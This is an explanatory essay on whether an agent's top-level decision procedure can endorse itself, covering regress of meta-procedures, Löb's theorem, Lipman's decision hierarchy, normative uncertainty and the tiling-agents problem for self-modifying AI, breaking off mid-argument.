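# Can an agent have a top-level decision procedure that endorses itself?

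## What would it mean for a decision procedure to endorse itself?

A decision procedure is the method by which an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, turns what it knows and wants into a choice. Some agents can also examine and change their method, which requires a meta-procedure: a procedure for choosing which decision procedure to use, keep or improve. The meta-procedure can be questioned too. An agent's top-level procedure is the highest one it runs, which no other procedure of its own has selected. Philosophers have long asked how anyone could justify their standards without relying on them. Logicians have had theorems about one version of this problem since the 1930s, and more recently researchers in agent foundations, the theory of idealised reasoners and choosers, have tried to apply those theorems to agents that redesign themselves.

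The problem arises for agents that are part of the world they act on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game and never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can change how he thinks. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, and she is smaller than it and made of the same stuff. She can therefore modify herself, and she has to use her current mind to work out which changes would help.

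### The boundary

In a parable from discussions of agent foundations, an agent spends much of its time on one slow computation. Its best algorithm takes about N^n steps on an input of size N. The agent diverts some effort to looking for a better algorithm and almost at once finds one that takes N^(n−1). With N = 1,000 and n = 3, that means a million steps instead of a billion, so the diversion looks like an excellent decision. But when the agent began to look, it did not know that a faster algorithm existed, and it might have looked for a year and found nothing.

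The agent builds a meta-procedure to decide when research is worth the time. The first version is clumsy and takes a lot of resources to run, so the agent improves it, then builds another layer to decide how much time to spend on such improvements. A stupid but fast predator eats the agent while it is still refining procedures several layers up.

The parable comes with a distinction between an agent's interior and its boundary. The interior is everything the agent has examined and chosen using some further procedure. The boundary is the outermost layer, which the agent hasn't checked because it ran out of time or memory. For example, a firm might review its projects, and once a year review how it does those reviews. The project reviews are in its interior, but the yearly review is on the boundary because nobody at the firm has ever compared it with another way of doing the same job.

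Suppose someone asks the agent why it spent a particular second looking for a faster algorithm. It did so because its research budget called for it, and it follows that budget because the budget did better than others in past trials. It trusts the trials because of some method for designing trials. After a few more questions like this, the agent would have to cite something it does without having tested it. This untested practice guides everything below it but has had the least scrutiny. Each practice that previously held this position turned out to be wasteful once the agent examined it, so the current one probably is too.

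An endless series of levels would not by itself be absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* points out that the axioms of arithmetic generate an infinite regress, in which every number has a successor, and that hardly anyone objects, because there is no independent reason to think the numbers run out. A regress of events, each caused by an earlier one, is more troubling because there is evidence that past time is finite. Procedures that an agent has to run are more like the events, because each one takes time and memory, and an agent with a finite supply of both will stop somewhere. The sort of endorsement wanted determines whether stopping there is a defect, and whether a procedure could examine itself instead of requiring another level.

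### Proof, preference and ranking

"Endorse" has at least three meanings in this literature, and they come apart.

A procedure is self-certifying if it can prove that whatever it concludes is true. Logicians can treat this sense of self-endorsement most exactly. The reference entry *tiling agents*, on agents that build similar or slightly better versions of themselves, also uses this sense. In a purely logical setting, it takes trust to mean having a formal proof that the later agents' conclusions will be true.

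A procedure is stable if, given the chance to change itself, it does not prefer to. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) make this precise by dividing an agent into moments, each a single occasion of choice. One moment trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. They add that such a claim only makes sense relative to a stated set of possible modifications. For example, an agent whose only available changes are harmful will be stable however badly it decides.

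A procedure is self-recommending if, by its own standard, it ranks at least as high as every rival on a list of rules. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), which discusses systematic ways of setting degrees of belief from evidence. Someone looking for an accurate inductive method can at best pick the one with the highest estimated accuracy, because identifying the most accurate one would require already knowing the answers. But making the estimate also takes an inductive method, and different methods may favor different ones. Lewis compares this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines. A reader would have to decide whose rankings to believe before using them to choose a magazine.

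Lewis calls a method "immodest" if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. Applying this definition requires specifying the competing methods, the measure of accuracy, and the available evidence. A method that is immodest on the current evidence can stop being immodest when new evidence arrives.

A decision rule can be stable without being self-recommending. Suppose a delivery firm's planning program scores planning rules by the number of parcels they would deliver on time over the coming year. It predicts 9,000 for its current rule and 9,200 for a rival, but installing the rival would halt deliveries for a few days and reduce the total by 300. Switching would therefore yield 8,900, so the program does not prefer to switch, and its current rule is stable. The rule is not self-recommending, because the rival is better by the rule's own standard. If installation reduced the total by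 only 100, the current rule would not be stable either. Lewis argues that anyone who trusts a method that recommends a competitor ought to switch to the competitor, so self-recommendation is necessary for stable trust. That holds for someone who cares only about accuracy and can change methods without losing anything.

A method can recommend itself even more easily when no proof is required. Lewis borrows the example of a crystal-gazer who is asked whether her method is reliable. She puts the question to her crystal ball, and the ball shows "Yes". Her method recommends itself, but this proves nothing and gives nobody else a reason to rely on it. Lewis concludes that failing this test counts against a method, but passing it does not show that the method is better than the others that pass.

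An agent that has no preference for changing may still change, which complicates the idea of stability. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option whose expected value clears a fixed threshold. It will accept a copy of itself as a replacement if the copy clears the threshold. For the same reason, it may also accept a maximiser, an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected value. The satisficer has no preference for changing, so it seems to pass the test that Demski and colleagues set, yet it could be replaced at the first offer. The entry *reflective stability* uses that name for a stricter property, which the satisficer lacks. An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if it will construct only successors that think as it does in that respect.

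### Theories, proofs and truth

The self-certifying sense requires some concepts from logic. Here, a theory T is a set of axioms that a computer can list, together with everything provable from them. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it without interpreting the formulas.

The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has a symbol for zero, a mark for "the next number" (0′ is one, 0″ is two), and signs for addition and multiplication. Two of its axioms are x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′. They already yield a proof that one plus one is two: 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′ by the second axiom, and (0′ + 0)′ = 0″ by the first. PA also has the principle of induction, which for any formula φ reads

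φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(x′)) → ∀x φ(x).

In words, if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has one such axiom for each formula, so it has infinitely many axioms, but a machine can still tell whether a given sentence is one of them.

PA is a theory about numbers, but it can also express statements about its own proofs if every formula has a code number, an idea due to Kurt Gödel. In a simplified version, the symbol 0 has number 1, the symbol = has number 2, and these numbers become exponents on successive primes. The formula "0=0" then has the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the formula. Whole proofs get codes in a similar way. "The number x codes a proof in T of the formula with code y" becomes a statement of arithmetic, which a machine can check for any given pair of numbers. "T proves φ" becomes the statement that such an x exists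 for the code of φ. Logicians abbreviate this as □φ, or □_T φ where the theory needs naming.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that whenever T proves φ, it also proves □φ, because it can verify the proof line by line, but that when T does not prove φ, it may be unable to prove ¬□φ, because no finite search through possible proofs would show that φ has none.

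A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. It is sound if all its theorems are true, and that is a stronger demand. A theory whose single axiom places Paris on the Danube is perfectly consistent. For arithmetical theories the usual way to express consistency is to pick one plain falsehood and deny that T proves it:

Con(T) is the statement ¬□_T(0 = 1).

Soundness is harder to express. One would like a single sentence to the effect that everything T proves is true, but a theorem usually credited to Alfred Tarski shows that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own language. Logicians therefore use a reflection principle, which is normally a whole family of statements. The local version has one member for each sentence φ:

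□φ → φ.

If T proves φ, then φ. The uniform version covers formulas with a blank in them, and every number put into the blank:

∀x(□φ(x) → φ(x)).

If φ(x) is "x is even or odd", local reflection supplies a separate statement for each natural number, while uniform reflection supplies one statement about all of them. In general, the separate statements together don't prove the single one. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) describes uniform reflection as the better-behaved notion. Consistency is the weakest of these principles. When φ is 0 = 1, local reflection reduces to ¬□(0 = 1), which is Con(T), because T already refutes 0 = 1.

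Reflection is the formal counterpart of being self-certifying. As *The Reduction Property Revisited* (2019) points out, accepting the axioms of T seems to commit someone to reflection, the principle that what T proves is true, even though this principle does not follow from the axioms.

### The two theorems

That it does not follow is a consequence of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If T is consistent and contains enough elementary arithmetic, then T does not prove that T is consistent:

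T ⊬ Con(T).

The symbol ⊢ means "proves", and ⊬ means "does not prove". The theorem concerns what T proves about itself. Another theory can prove Con(T), such as the one formed by adding Con(T) to T as an axiom. The theorem also gives no reason to doubt that T is consistent.

Assuming PA is consistent, adding the false axiom that PA is inconsistent gives an arithmetical example of a theory that is consistent but not sound. If the new theory led to a contradiction, PA alone could refute the added axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

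Martin Löb's theorem, published in 1955, settles exactly which instances of local reflection a theory can prove about itself. For any sentence φ,

T ⊢ □φ → φ if and only if T ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, a theory can prove "if this theory proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. For example, Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove this statement for 1 + 1 = 2, but the result adds nothing because PA already proves that 1 + 1 = 2. Goodstein's theorem, which states that every number sequence of a certain kind eventually reaches zero, is true but not provable in PA. PA therefore cannot prove that if it proves Goodstein's theorem, then the theorem is true.

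There is a version of Löb's result that T can prove about itself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives it in box notation:

□(□φ → φ) → □φ.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's in which φ is 0 = 1. Both theorems assume that the box stands for a formula that expresses provability in the ordinary way. With some contrived substitutes, a theory can prove a sentence that appears to express its own consistency. The proof of Löb's theorem and the reason these substitutes help little are part of the question of why a reasoner cannot prove its own reasoning sound.

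### A second "reflection principle"

Probability theory has a different principle that is also called reflection. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen introduced it in 1984, and Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, states it roughly as the requirement that a person's present degree of belief in a proposition equal the degree they expect to have later. Someone who thinks it equally likely that tomorrow they will be 90% sure or 30% sure of rain at the weekend should be 60% sure today. Spohn (2023) calls the principle forward-looking and notes that it holds only under restrictions. For example, a person who expects to be drunk tomorrow should not adopt tomorrow's confidence about driving. The logical principle links proof to truth, while van Fraassen's links present opinions to later ones, and an agent could satisfy either without the other.

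### Counting past the whole numbers

When a theory cannot prove its own reflection principle, logicians can still add that principle from outside. The new theory has its own reflection principle, which it cannot prove either, and *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) notes that the addition can then be repeated. To keep track of the repetitions, logicians need a way of counting that continues past all the finite numbers.

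An ordinal is a position in a counting order that continues past the whole numbers. The first position after all the whole numbers is ω, followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on. The first position after all of those is ω+ω. If one endless queue stood behind another, ω would be the front of the second queue and ω+ω would be the first place behind both.

Every descending path through the ordinals is finite, even when infinitely many positions lie below the starting point. For example, no position is immediately below ω+ω, so the first step down from it must skip to some lower position, say ω+5. From there, it takes at most five steps to reach ω. Nothing is immediately below ω either, so the next step must land on a whole number, say 1,000, from which at most 1,000 steps remain. This descent takes at most 1,007 steps. Other choices allow longer descents, and no bound fixed in advance covers them all,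 but each one ends. A descent through the negative whole numbers, by contrast, can continue forever (−1, −2, −3 and so on).

A computer can handle ordinals if it has an ordinal notation, a code that lets it name and compare them. Pairs of whole numbers are enough for the ordinals up to ω+ω. For example, (0, 7) stands for 7, (1, 5) for ω+5 and (2, 0) for ω+ω. The computer compares two pairs by their first entries, and by their second entries only if the first are equal.

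For an ordinal α, T+α is the theory reached from T by adding reflection principles step by step, α times. T+1 is T with the reflection principle for T, and T+2 adds the principle for T+1. T+ω combines all the finite stages. It still cannot prove its own reflection principle, so adding that principle gives T+(ω+1).

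## Does deciding how to decide ever come to an end?

Expected utility theory requires an agent to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it first to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. This is because the digit follows logically from things the gambler already knows. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would lead to paradox. Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) starts from this remark and the regress behind it. An agent that economises on thinking has to decide how much thinking to do, and that decision also takes thinking.

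There is also a regress of norms. Someone who doubts that expected utility is the right standard needs a further standard for acting under that doubt, and may doubt that one too. Free and unlimited computing power would end the regress of effort, but not this one.

### What thinking costs

Suppose an agent can look for improvements at several levels. At level 1 it looks for a better way to choose actions, at level 2 for a better way to run that search, and so on. Searching at any level uses up 5 units of whatever the agent values. Level 1 gains 20 units, and each later level gains half as much as the one before.

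| Levels used | Gain from the last level | Total gain | Total cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 5 | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 37.5 | 20 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 38.75 | 25 | 13.75 |

The agent does best by stopping after two or three levels. Its total gain can never exceed 40, while its total loss from deliberating grows without limit. By the eighth level the loss exceeds the gain, so the agent would have done better to act without thinking at all.

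This is easy to see because the table lists gains that the agent hasn't had yet. A working agent needs a rule, such as stopping when it expects no net gain from the next level, and it needs a way to form that expectation. Suppose it makes a forecast before each level, and each forecast lowers its total by 1. It learns from the third forecast that level 3 would only break even, and it stops with 17, which is a good result. But it chose to use forecasts, and forecasts of that quality, without asking whether they were worth the reduction.

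The agent could instead stop, without forecasting, as soon as a level yields no net gain. In the table, this rule takes the agent through level 3 and leaves it with 20. If level 4 would have gained 100 instead of 2.5, the agent would still stop after level 3 and never find out what it missed. The rule therefore makes sense only if the agent has good reason to believe that gains shrink from level to level.

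Experience can support that belief. Engineers who train machine-learning systems often use an automatic search to pick a system's settings. The search has settings of its own, but hardly anyone runs another search over those. Each extra level usually helps less than the one before, and it multiplies the number of runs. If each level compares ten versions of the level below, three levels take a thousand runs. The engineers have no proof that returns diminish, but they have seen it happen often enough to rely on it.

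Weatherson (2024), in *Ties*, describes a supermarket shopper, David, who takes the nearest can of chickpeas unless it is badly dented or leaking, reads the date on the milk, and opens the egg carton to look for cracks. He doesn't turn the carton over to check underneath, because the one time he tried, the eggs fell on the floor. Weatherson argues that a way of choosing that takes less effort can be the rational one even if its results are slightly worse on average. On this view, David's habits seem sensible, since he checks most where things go wrong most often. He has tested one alternative, but he hasn't compared his whole routine with others, and doing so would probably take more time and effort than a better routine could save.

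### When may an agent stop?

Lin's *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* starts from the fact that people do stop deliberating, and asks what would make stopping rational. On Lin's account, an agent may stop after finitely many steps, once further deliberation is no longer clearly better than taking one of the available actions, even if the agent can't show that acting now is best. In the table, the agent may stop at level 3, where another round of thought would bring no net gain.

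That condition is still about how things look to the agent, and an agent with an undiscovered 100 at level 4 would meet it. Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, classes Lin's solution as a form of externalism, the view that at least one standard applies to agents whatever they believe about it. Tarsney links the solution to adaptive rationality, the idea that a simple rule of thumb can be rational because it suits the environment in which the agent uses it. A rule that stops at level 3 suits a world of shrinking gains, and an agent in such a world can follow the rule successfully without having established that gains shrink.

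The social theorist Jon Elster proposed ending the regress by satisficing, in which at some level the agent decides that it has deliberated enough and takes an option that is good enough. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* objects that satisficing needs a stopping point as much as any other method does. Someone who books a hotel by satisficing might accept the first room that costs under $150, lies within five miles of the conference, has three stars and comes with breakfast. They had to choose those thresholds and the order in which to look at hotels, and they also need some way of relaxing the thresholds if nothing meets them. People often deliberate about these things.

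*Normative Uncertainty and Information Value* (Harris, 2021) proposes that agents should "when forced, do your best". On this view, every decision is forced, because at each moment an agent either decides or keeps deliberating. An agent that waits until it has justified its procedure has therefore chosen to keep deliberating, which may be a bad choice if a predator is nearby. This seems right about what we can ask of an agent, but it doesn't improve the agent's judgment, since the ranking it uses when forced is still one it hasn't had time to examine.

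### Lipman's hierarchy

Lipman deals with the regress by letting it continue until further steps add nothing. In his example, an agent chooses between two actions. Action 0 pays $100. Action 1 pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number, so in one sense it knows what action 1 pays, but it hasn't worked out the answer. Lipman treats the answer as an unknown fact about the world. The agent assigns some probability to both "prime" and "not prime", although one of them is logically impossible. Computing then means ruling possibilities out.

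Suppose the agent thinks it 60% likely that the number is prime. Action 1 is then worth 0.4 × 200 = $80 on average, so the certain $100 looks better. But the agent could also test the number before choosing, which is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 200 = $140, minus the cost of the test. An accurate model of the agent's options must therefore include testing, and then it must also include the agent's doubts about the test, such as whether its calculator can handle a number that large. The agent might settle those doubts by buying a book of algorithms, but it may then doubt the book.

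Lipman calls the set of actions D₀. The set D₁ contains those actions and every procedure for reducing the agent's uncertainty about them. A procedure is a plan that specifies a first computation and, for each possible result, either another computation or an action. D₂ adds the procedures that also reduce uncertainty about the options in D₁, and so on. Lipman asks whether the series reaches a fixed point, a set that the next step leaves unchanged. At a fixed point, the model would include every way the agent could improve its choice and all of the agent's uncertainty about each one.

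Lipman shows that the series does not, in general, stop growing at D_ω, which collects everything from the finite levels. One procedure, for example, runs a computation about the uncertainty at level 0, then one about the uncertainty that enters at level 1, and so on through every finite level. Everything in D_ω comes from some finite level and can only deal with uncertainty from below that level. This procedure deals with uncertainty from all of them, so it is not in D_ω. An agent that faces all this uncertainty can still use it, so it belongs in D_(ω+1).

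Excluding the climbing procedure because it never acts would not remove the problem, since a procedure with only two computations causes the same trouble. The first computation can return any whole number, and the second examines the uncertainty at the level with that number. If the result is 7, the agent examines the uncertainty at level 7 and then acts. The procedure always finishes after two steps, but no finite level is high enough to contain it.

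So the series has to continue through D_(ω+1), D_(ω+2) and the later ordinals. The difficulty returns at ω+ω, because the levels ω+1, ω+2, ω+3 and so on lead up to it, and a procedure can assign one of them to each whole number. Lipman therefore needs an ordinal that no such list of lower levels can lead up to. How high this is depends on how many histories a procedure can have, where a history is a record of the computations so far and their results. If the results are strings of ordinary characters, a procedure has at most as many histories as there are whole numbers. If each computation also draws on only finitely many levels, the first uncountable ordinal is high enough. It has too many levels below it to number 1, 2, 3 and so on, and any list of those levels that can be numbered this way has a ceiling that is also below it. Every procedure available at that point has therefore appeared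 at an earlier level, and another step adds nothing. For richer languages, Lipman's theorem uses larger ordinals.

At the fixed point, the options the agent has ranked already include every kind of further thought open to it, such as "think for longer first". Lipman argues that a modeller must then assume that the agent takes the option it perceives as best, because nothing could explain why it would choose a different one. The agent's perception may still be badly wrong. Lipman uses this argument to defend economists who model people as imperfect at choosing actions but optimal at choosing procedures, an assumption that had looked inconsistent but is consistent at the fixed point.

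The chosen procedure is stable because the agent's options include every available change and it prefers none of them. But Lipman remarks that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so the chosen one isn't self-certifying. The ranking also comes from outside the hierarchy. Lipman takes as given the agent's "gut-level" view of its options before it has computed anything, and requires only that adding new options leaves its view of the old ones unchanged. An agent with foolish first impressions will also have a fixed point and be just as stable there.

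The economist works through the ordinals, and the agent doesn't have to. The theorem also gives no method for finding the fixed point, or for getting from the facts of a situation to the agent's perceptions of it. These limits bear on another complaint in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, that problems defined by transfinite limits have little to do with the ones faced by people with small brains and little time. Lipman doesn't offer his model as a description of what goes on in someone's head, and it would be hopeless as one. The complaint has more force against anyone who uses the model as advice. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* also reports a result by the economist Philippe Mongin, in which a solution exists only if the agent's deliberation leads to the same action in every state of the world. Such deliberation would normally be irrational, since it ignores evidence.

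A further objection is that a good procedure at the top level may not make the decisions below it rational. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many clever people immediately answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5. Their policy of trusting quick reasoning unless something seems wrong may still be a good one, because checking everything takes a lot of time and effort, and any practical policy lets some mistakes through. If an action is rational whenever a rational higher procedure leads to it, then answering "10 cents" is rational too, which is hard to accept. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* therefore judges each level separately, so people can think badly even if they chose well how to think. On this approach, people face only the first few levels, because they can't do anything at the others, and the best thing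 to do about twelfth-order deliberation may be to skip it. This means that no single solution has to cover all the levels at once, but also that approving the top level doesn't settle whether everything beneath it is rational.

### One procedure instead of a stack

Some replies to the parable of the agent and the predator reject the stack of procedures. Whatever method led an agent to conclude that it needs a way of deciding when to revise its decision procedure was already dealing with procedures, so the agent may as well apply that method to the method itself. Anything it learned about making decisions would then also help it make decisions about decisions. A related suggestion is that the layers soon start to resemble one another. The program at layer 3, which improves layer 2, could be general enough to improve itself as well, so no layer 4 would be needed.

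This saves the agent from having to write a new program at every level. Running the program still takes computation, so in the earlier example the agent has to decide how many rounds of self-improvement to run. A procedure that can handle every kind of decision must also have many parts, and those parts constantly make small decisions. A chess program, for example, has to choose which line of play to examine next. It can't use its whole decision procedure to make that choice, because running the procedure involves making thousands of such choices.

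Checking each quick judgement afterwards doesn't work either. An agent that makes a thousand quick judgements a second, and needs a minute to justify each one, falls behind by more than sixteen hours of checking for every second it operates. It would have to justify its quick rules in bulk, ideally with reasoning simple enough to run as fast as the rules themselves.

An agent with a loop can always cite its procedure when asked why it uses that procedure. But this answer is no better a justification than the crystal ball's "Yes" in Lewis's example.

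Turing reinforcement learning, another design from agent foundations, has a fixed top level that is meant to be justified in some other way. It splits the agent into a core, which is a learning algorithm that never changes, and an envelope, which is a computer on which the core can run programs. The core treats the envelope as part of its environment, though a somewhat more predictable part than the rest. It learns from experience which programs are worth running and for how long, just as it learns anything else. All the meta-procedures of the parable would be programs in the envelope.

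The core is the agent's boundary, and a mathematical result about it called a regret bound is supposed to supply the justification. Regret is the difference between what the agent earned and what the best strategy in some comparison class would have earned over the same period. A typical bound has the form

R(T) ≤ c√T,

where R(T) is the regret after T steps and c is a constant. With c = 10, the agent can have lost at most 100 units after 100 steps, or 1 per step. After 10,000 steps it can have lost at most 1,000, or 0.1 per step. The average shortfall shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the agent does about as well as if it had known the best strategy from the start.

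The comparison class can't include a complete description of the world, because the agent is part of the world and couldn't hold one. The proposal instead uses incomplete models, which describe some regularities and leave the rest open. The agent exploits those that fit in its core and then uses the envelope to reach more complicated ones.

Here the regress stops at a level that someone has checked, although the agent hasn't. That seems to be a real improvement over stopping at a level nobody has checked. But the proof's assumptions are still unexamined, in particular the choice of incomplete models and their starting weights. If none of the models captures the regularities that matter in the agent's environment, the bound guarantees little. A bound on long-run averages also doesn't help an agent that makes a fatal mistake on the fifth step, and the parable ends with such a mistake.

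### When the standard is in doubt

All of this assumed that more of what the agent values is better, and that averaging is the right way to deal with risk. Someone might reasonably question the second assumption. A gamble with an even chance of 6 or 0 scores 3 under an averaging rule and 0 under a worst-case rule. An agent unsure which rule is correct needs some way to combine the two scores, and it may also be unsure which way of combining them is correct.

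Tarsney separates this problem from the effort of thinking by considering an unbounded agent, which reasons instantly and effortlessly but doesn't know which basic standards are right. Suppose a standard applies only to agents who accept it. If the agent gives some probability to a rival standard that forbids its planned action, it can't just follow the standard that permits the action. It needs a higher standard for acting when standards disagree. Tarsney thinks a reasonable agent should be at least a little unsure at every level, since even the physical sciences don't provide certainty and people have much less evidence about standards. Then no level settles the question, and nothing the agent could do would count as rational. Tarsney finds this unacceptable and infers that at least one standard must apply to agents whether or not they accept it.

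The inference fails if the disagreement shrinks toward zero as the levels rise. Tarsney regards a convergence theorem by Philip Trammell as the most promising argument that it does. The scores from one level become the uncertain values for the next. For example, an agent facing the earlier gamble on 6 or 0 might give probability one half to the averaging rule and one half to a cautious rule, which scores an act halfway between its average and its minimum. At level 1, the averaging rule gives 3 and the cautious rule gives 1.5. At level 2, the agent in effect faces an even chance of 3 or 1.5, so the averaging rule gives 2.25 and the cautious rule gives 1.875, which is halfway between 2.25 and the minimum of 1.5. The gap between the rules has shrunk from 1.5 to 0.375, and each further level divides it by four.

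The table compares this with a pairing of the averaging rule and the worst-case rule, again with probability one half for each at every level.

| Level | Averaging (with cautious) | Cautious | Averaging (with worst-case) | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.875 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.063 | 1.969 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.016 | 1.992 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Limit | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

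In the first pairing, the two scores approach 2 but are never equal. If the alternative is a certain 2, the averaging rule favours the gamble at every finite level and the cautious rule favours the certain 2, so an agent that checked a few levels for agreement wouldn't find any. It could still calculate the limit, because the averaging score plus twice the cautious score is 6 at every level. If both scores approach the same number x, then 3x = 6 and x = 2.

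Trammell's theorem gives conditions under which this must happen. At each level the agent must consider only finitely many rules. Every rule must score every act, and the scores must lie on one shared scale on which the size of a difference is meaningful. Each rule must also be "compromising", meaning that its score for an act falls strictly between the lowest and highest scores from the level below, unless those are equal. Two more conditions guarantee convergence as the agent moves up the finite levels. Small changes in a rule's input scores must cause only small changes in its output score, and the agent must assign the same probabilities to the same rules at every level.

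Without those last two conditions, the lowest score might rise towards 1 and the highest fall towards 3, leaving a gap of 2 after all the finite levels. The agent could then have several opinions about what to do with the gap, which starts a new level at ω. As in Lipman's construction, continuing for long enough solves the problem. While any gap remains, every new level raises the lowest score, and a sequence of real numbers can't keep rising through uncountably many levels, so the gap must close before the first uncountable ordinal.

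The pairing with the worst-case rule also reaches a limit, although the worst-case rule isn't compromising. So an agent can be unsure at every level and still arrive at a definite verdict. But in this case the gamble scores 0, which means the agent should prefer a certain 0.01 to an even chance of 6. The worst-case rule alone determines this result, even though the agent gave that rule only half of its confidence. This happens because the averaging rule mixes in some of the worst-case score at every level, while the worst-case rule's score stays at 0.

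A doubt much smaller than one half has the same effect. Suppose an act has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0, and the agent has 99% confidence in the averaging rule at every level. The averaging score is 0.99 at level 1 and 0.99ⁿ at level n. By level 917 it has dropped below 0.0001, so the agent would give up a 99% chance of 1 for a guaranteed 0.0001. The agent's doubts about averaging were small at every level, but continuing to move up levels turned them into near-total caution. The decision to continue came from the method rather than from any rule in the hierarchy. So did the shared scale and the unchanging probabilities, and the agent doesn't doubt any of these at any level.

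If the agent also takes seriously a best-case rule, which scores every act by its highest value, the range for the original gamble stays at 0 to 6 at every level. Trammell's approach can still work with some rules of this kind, provided that levels with only compromising rules keep recurring as the agent moves up. It is hard to see what would justify an agent in assuming that they do.

Tarsney objects that several well-known proposals break the conditions. Following whichever theory seems most probable doesn't compromise between theories. Choosing the option most likely to be right doesn't appear to measure how much better one option is than another. Many moral theories also lack such a measure, or leave some options unranked. An unbounded agent should arguably give some probability to infinitely many theories, with no limit on how high or low their scores go, and this can prevent convergence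 even if each theory is well behaved.

The shared scale is also a substantial assumption. The philosopher William MacAskill gives a case with two acts. Act A is worth 0 with probability 18/23 and 4 with probability 5/23. Act B is worth 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The agent gives probability 18/23 to averaging and 5/23 to a rule that averages the square roots of how far each act exceeds the worse one. Averaging gives A 20/23 and B 18/23, and the square-root rule gives A 10/23 and B 18/23. If only differences between the acts matter, the agent may subtract each rule's lower score from both of its scores and then multiply everything by 23/2. Averaging now gives A 1 and B 0, and the square-root rule gives A 0 and B 4, so the acts have swapped their original values. If the agent rescales this way at every level, they keep swapping forever.

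Defenders of convergence reply that rescaling partway up the hierarchy is illegitimate, and that the square-root rule makes no sense because its verdicts depend on the choice of units. They may be right, but an agent that was unsure about its standards might be unsure about this too, and the theorem applies only if the agent has settled the question. Harris argues against another of the theorem's conditions, that the agent should treat its uncertainty the same way at every level.

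Andrew Sepielli expects less from the hierarchy. He distinguishes doubt that an agent feels while deliberating from doubt that shows only in what the agent wouldn't bet its life on. A guitarist has at most the second kind of doubt about the names of the strings, and can simply play. Sepielli argues that acting on a standard always involves a leap, but that leaping despite doubts about a meta-rule is less reckless than leaping despite doubts about an ordinary moral rule. Tarsney accepts this for creatures with limited minds, but finds it much less plausible that an unbounded agent could never be fully rational.

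Tarsney's solution stops at the second order, with the enkratic principle. In Tarsney's version, agents should maximise expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons in its favour. The principle takes account of an agent's doubts about what is valuable or morally right, but not of doubts about how to respond to uncertainty, including doubts about the principle itself. If the numbers 6 and 0 measure choiceworthiness, the gamble scores 3 in one step, however confident the agent is in the worst-case rule. The endless climb through higher orders gave the same gamble a score of 2 or 0.

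Other philosophers, including Weatherson, stop one level earlier and hold that people should do what the true first-order standard requires even if they have good grounds for rejecting it. Tarsney illustrates the problem with an agent who is persuaded by strong arguments that eating factory-farmed meat is a serious wrong. On this view, if the arguments are mistaken and eating the meat is slightly better for the agent's own interests, the agent ought to eat it. The enkratic principle avoids that result because it takes the agent's moral beliefs into account. But it has a similar problem one level up, because it implies that an agent persuaded by equally strong arguments that worst-case reasoning is correct ought to go on maximising averages.

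## Why can't a reasoner prove that its own reasoning is sound?

If a procedure could prove that its own conclusions are true, no further procedure would have to check it, and the regress would end. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an agent that needs such a proof before it can act. The agent can build a successor, and the paper treats an agent that rewrites itself as one that builds its own replacement.

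The paper's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, explains why the agent should want a proof instead of a good test result. If an agent changes itself many times and each change carries a small separate risk, the total risk becomes too large. With 1,000 changes that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. Proofs don't accumulate risk like this, because if the axioms are true, the thousandth theorem is as reliable as the first. One commenter objected that the risks might shrink from 1% to 0.1%, then 0.01% and so on, for a total of only about 1.1%. That is correct, but something would have to make each change that much safer than the last, and another commenter doubted that anything would.

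### An agent and its successor

The builder, A1, and the successor, A0, have the same goal G, say keeping a greenhouse above freezing until morning. Both reason in the same theory T, which contains PA and some facts about the greenhouse. Each performs an act only after finding a proof in T that the act achieves G.

A1 can read A0's code, so it knows that A0 follows the rule. But it doesn't know which act A0 will choose. If it could predict that, it would have little reason to build A0, which is supposed to find plans that A1 can't. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle: an agent should be able to approve a successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do.

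Let B mean "A1 builds A0" and D(b) mean "A0 performs act b". A1 may build A0 only if it finds a proof in T of B → G. A1 might try to reason as follows.

1. If B, then A0 performs some act b. (A1 learns this from A0's code.)
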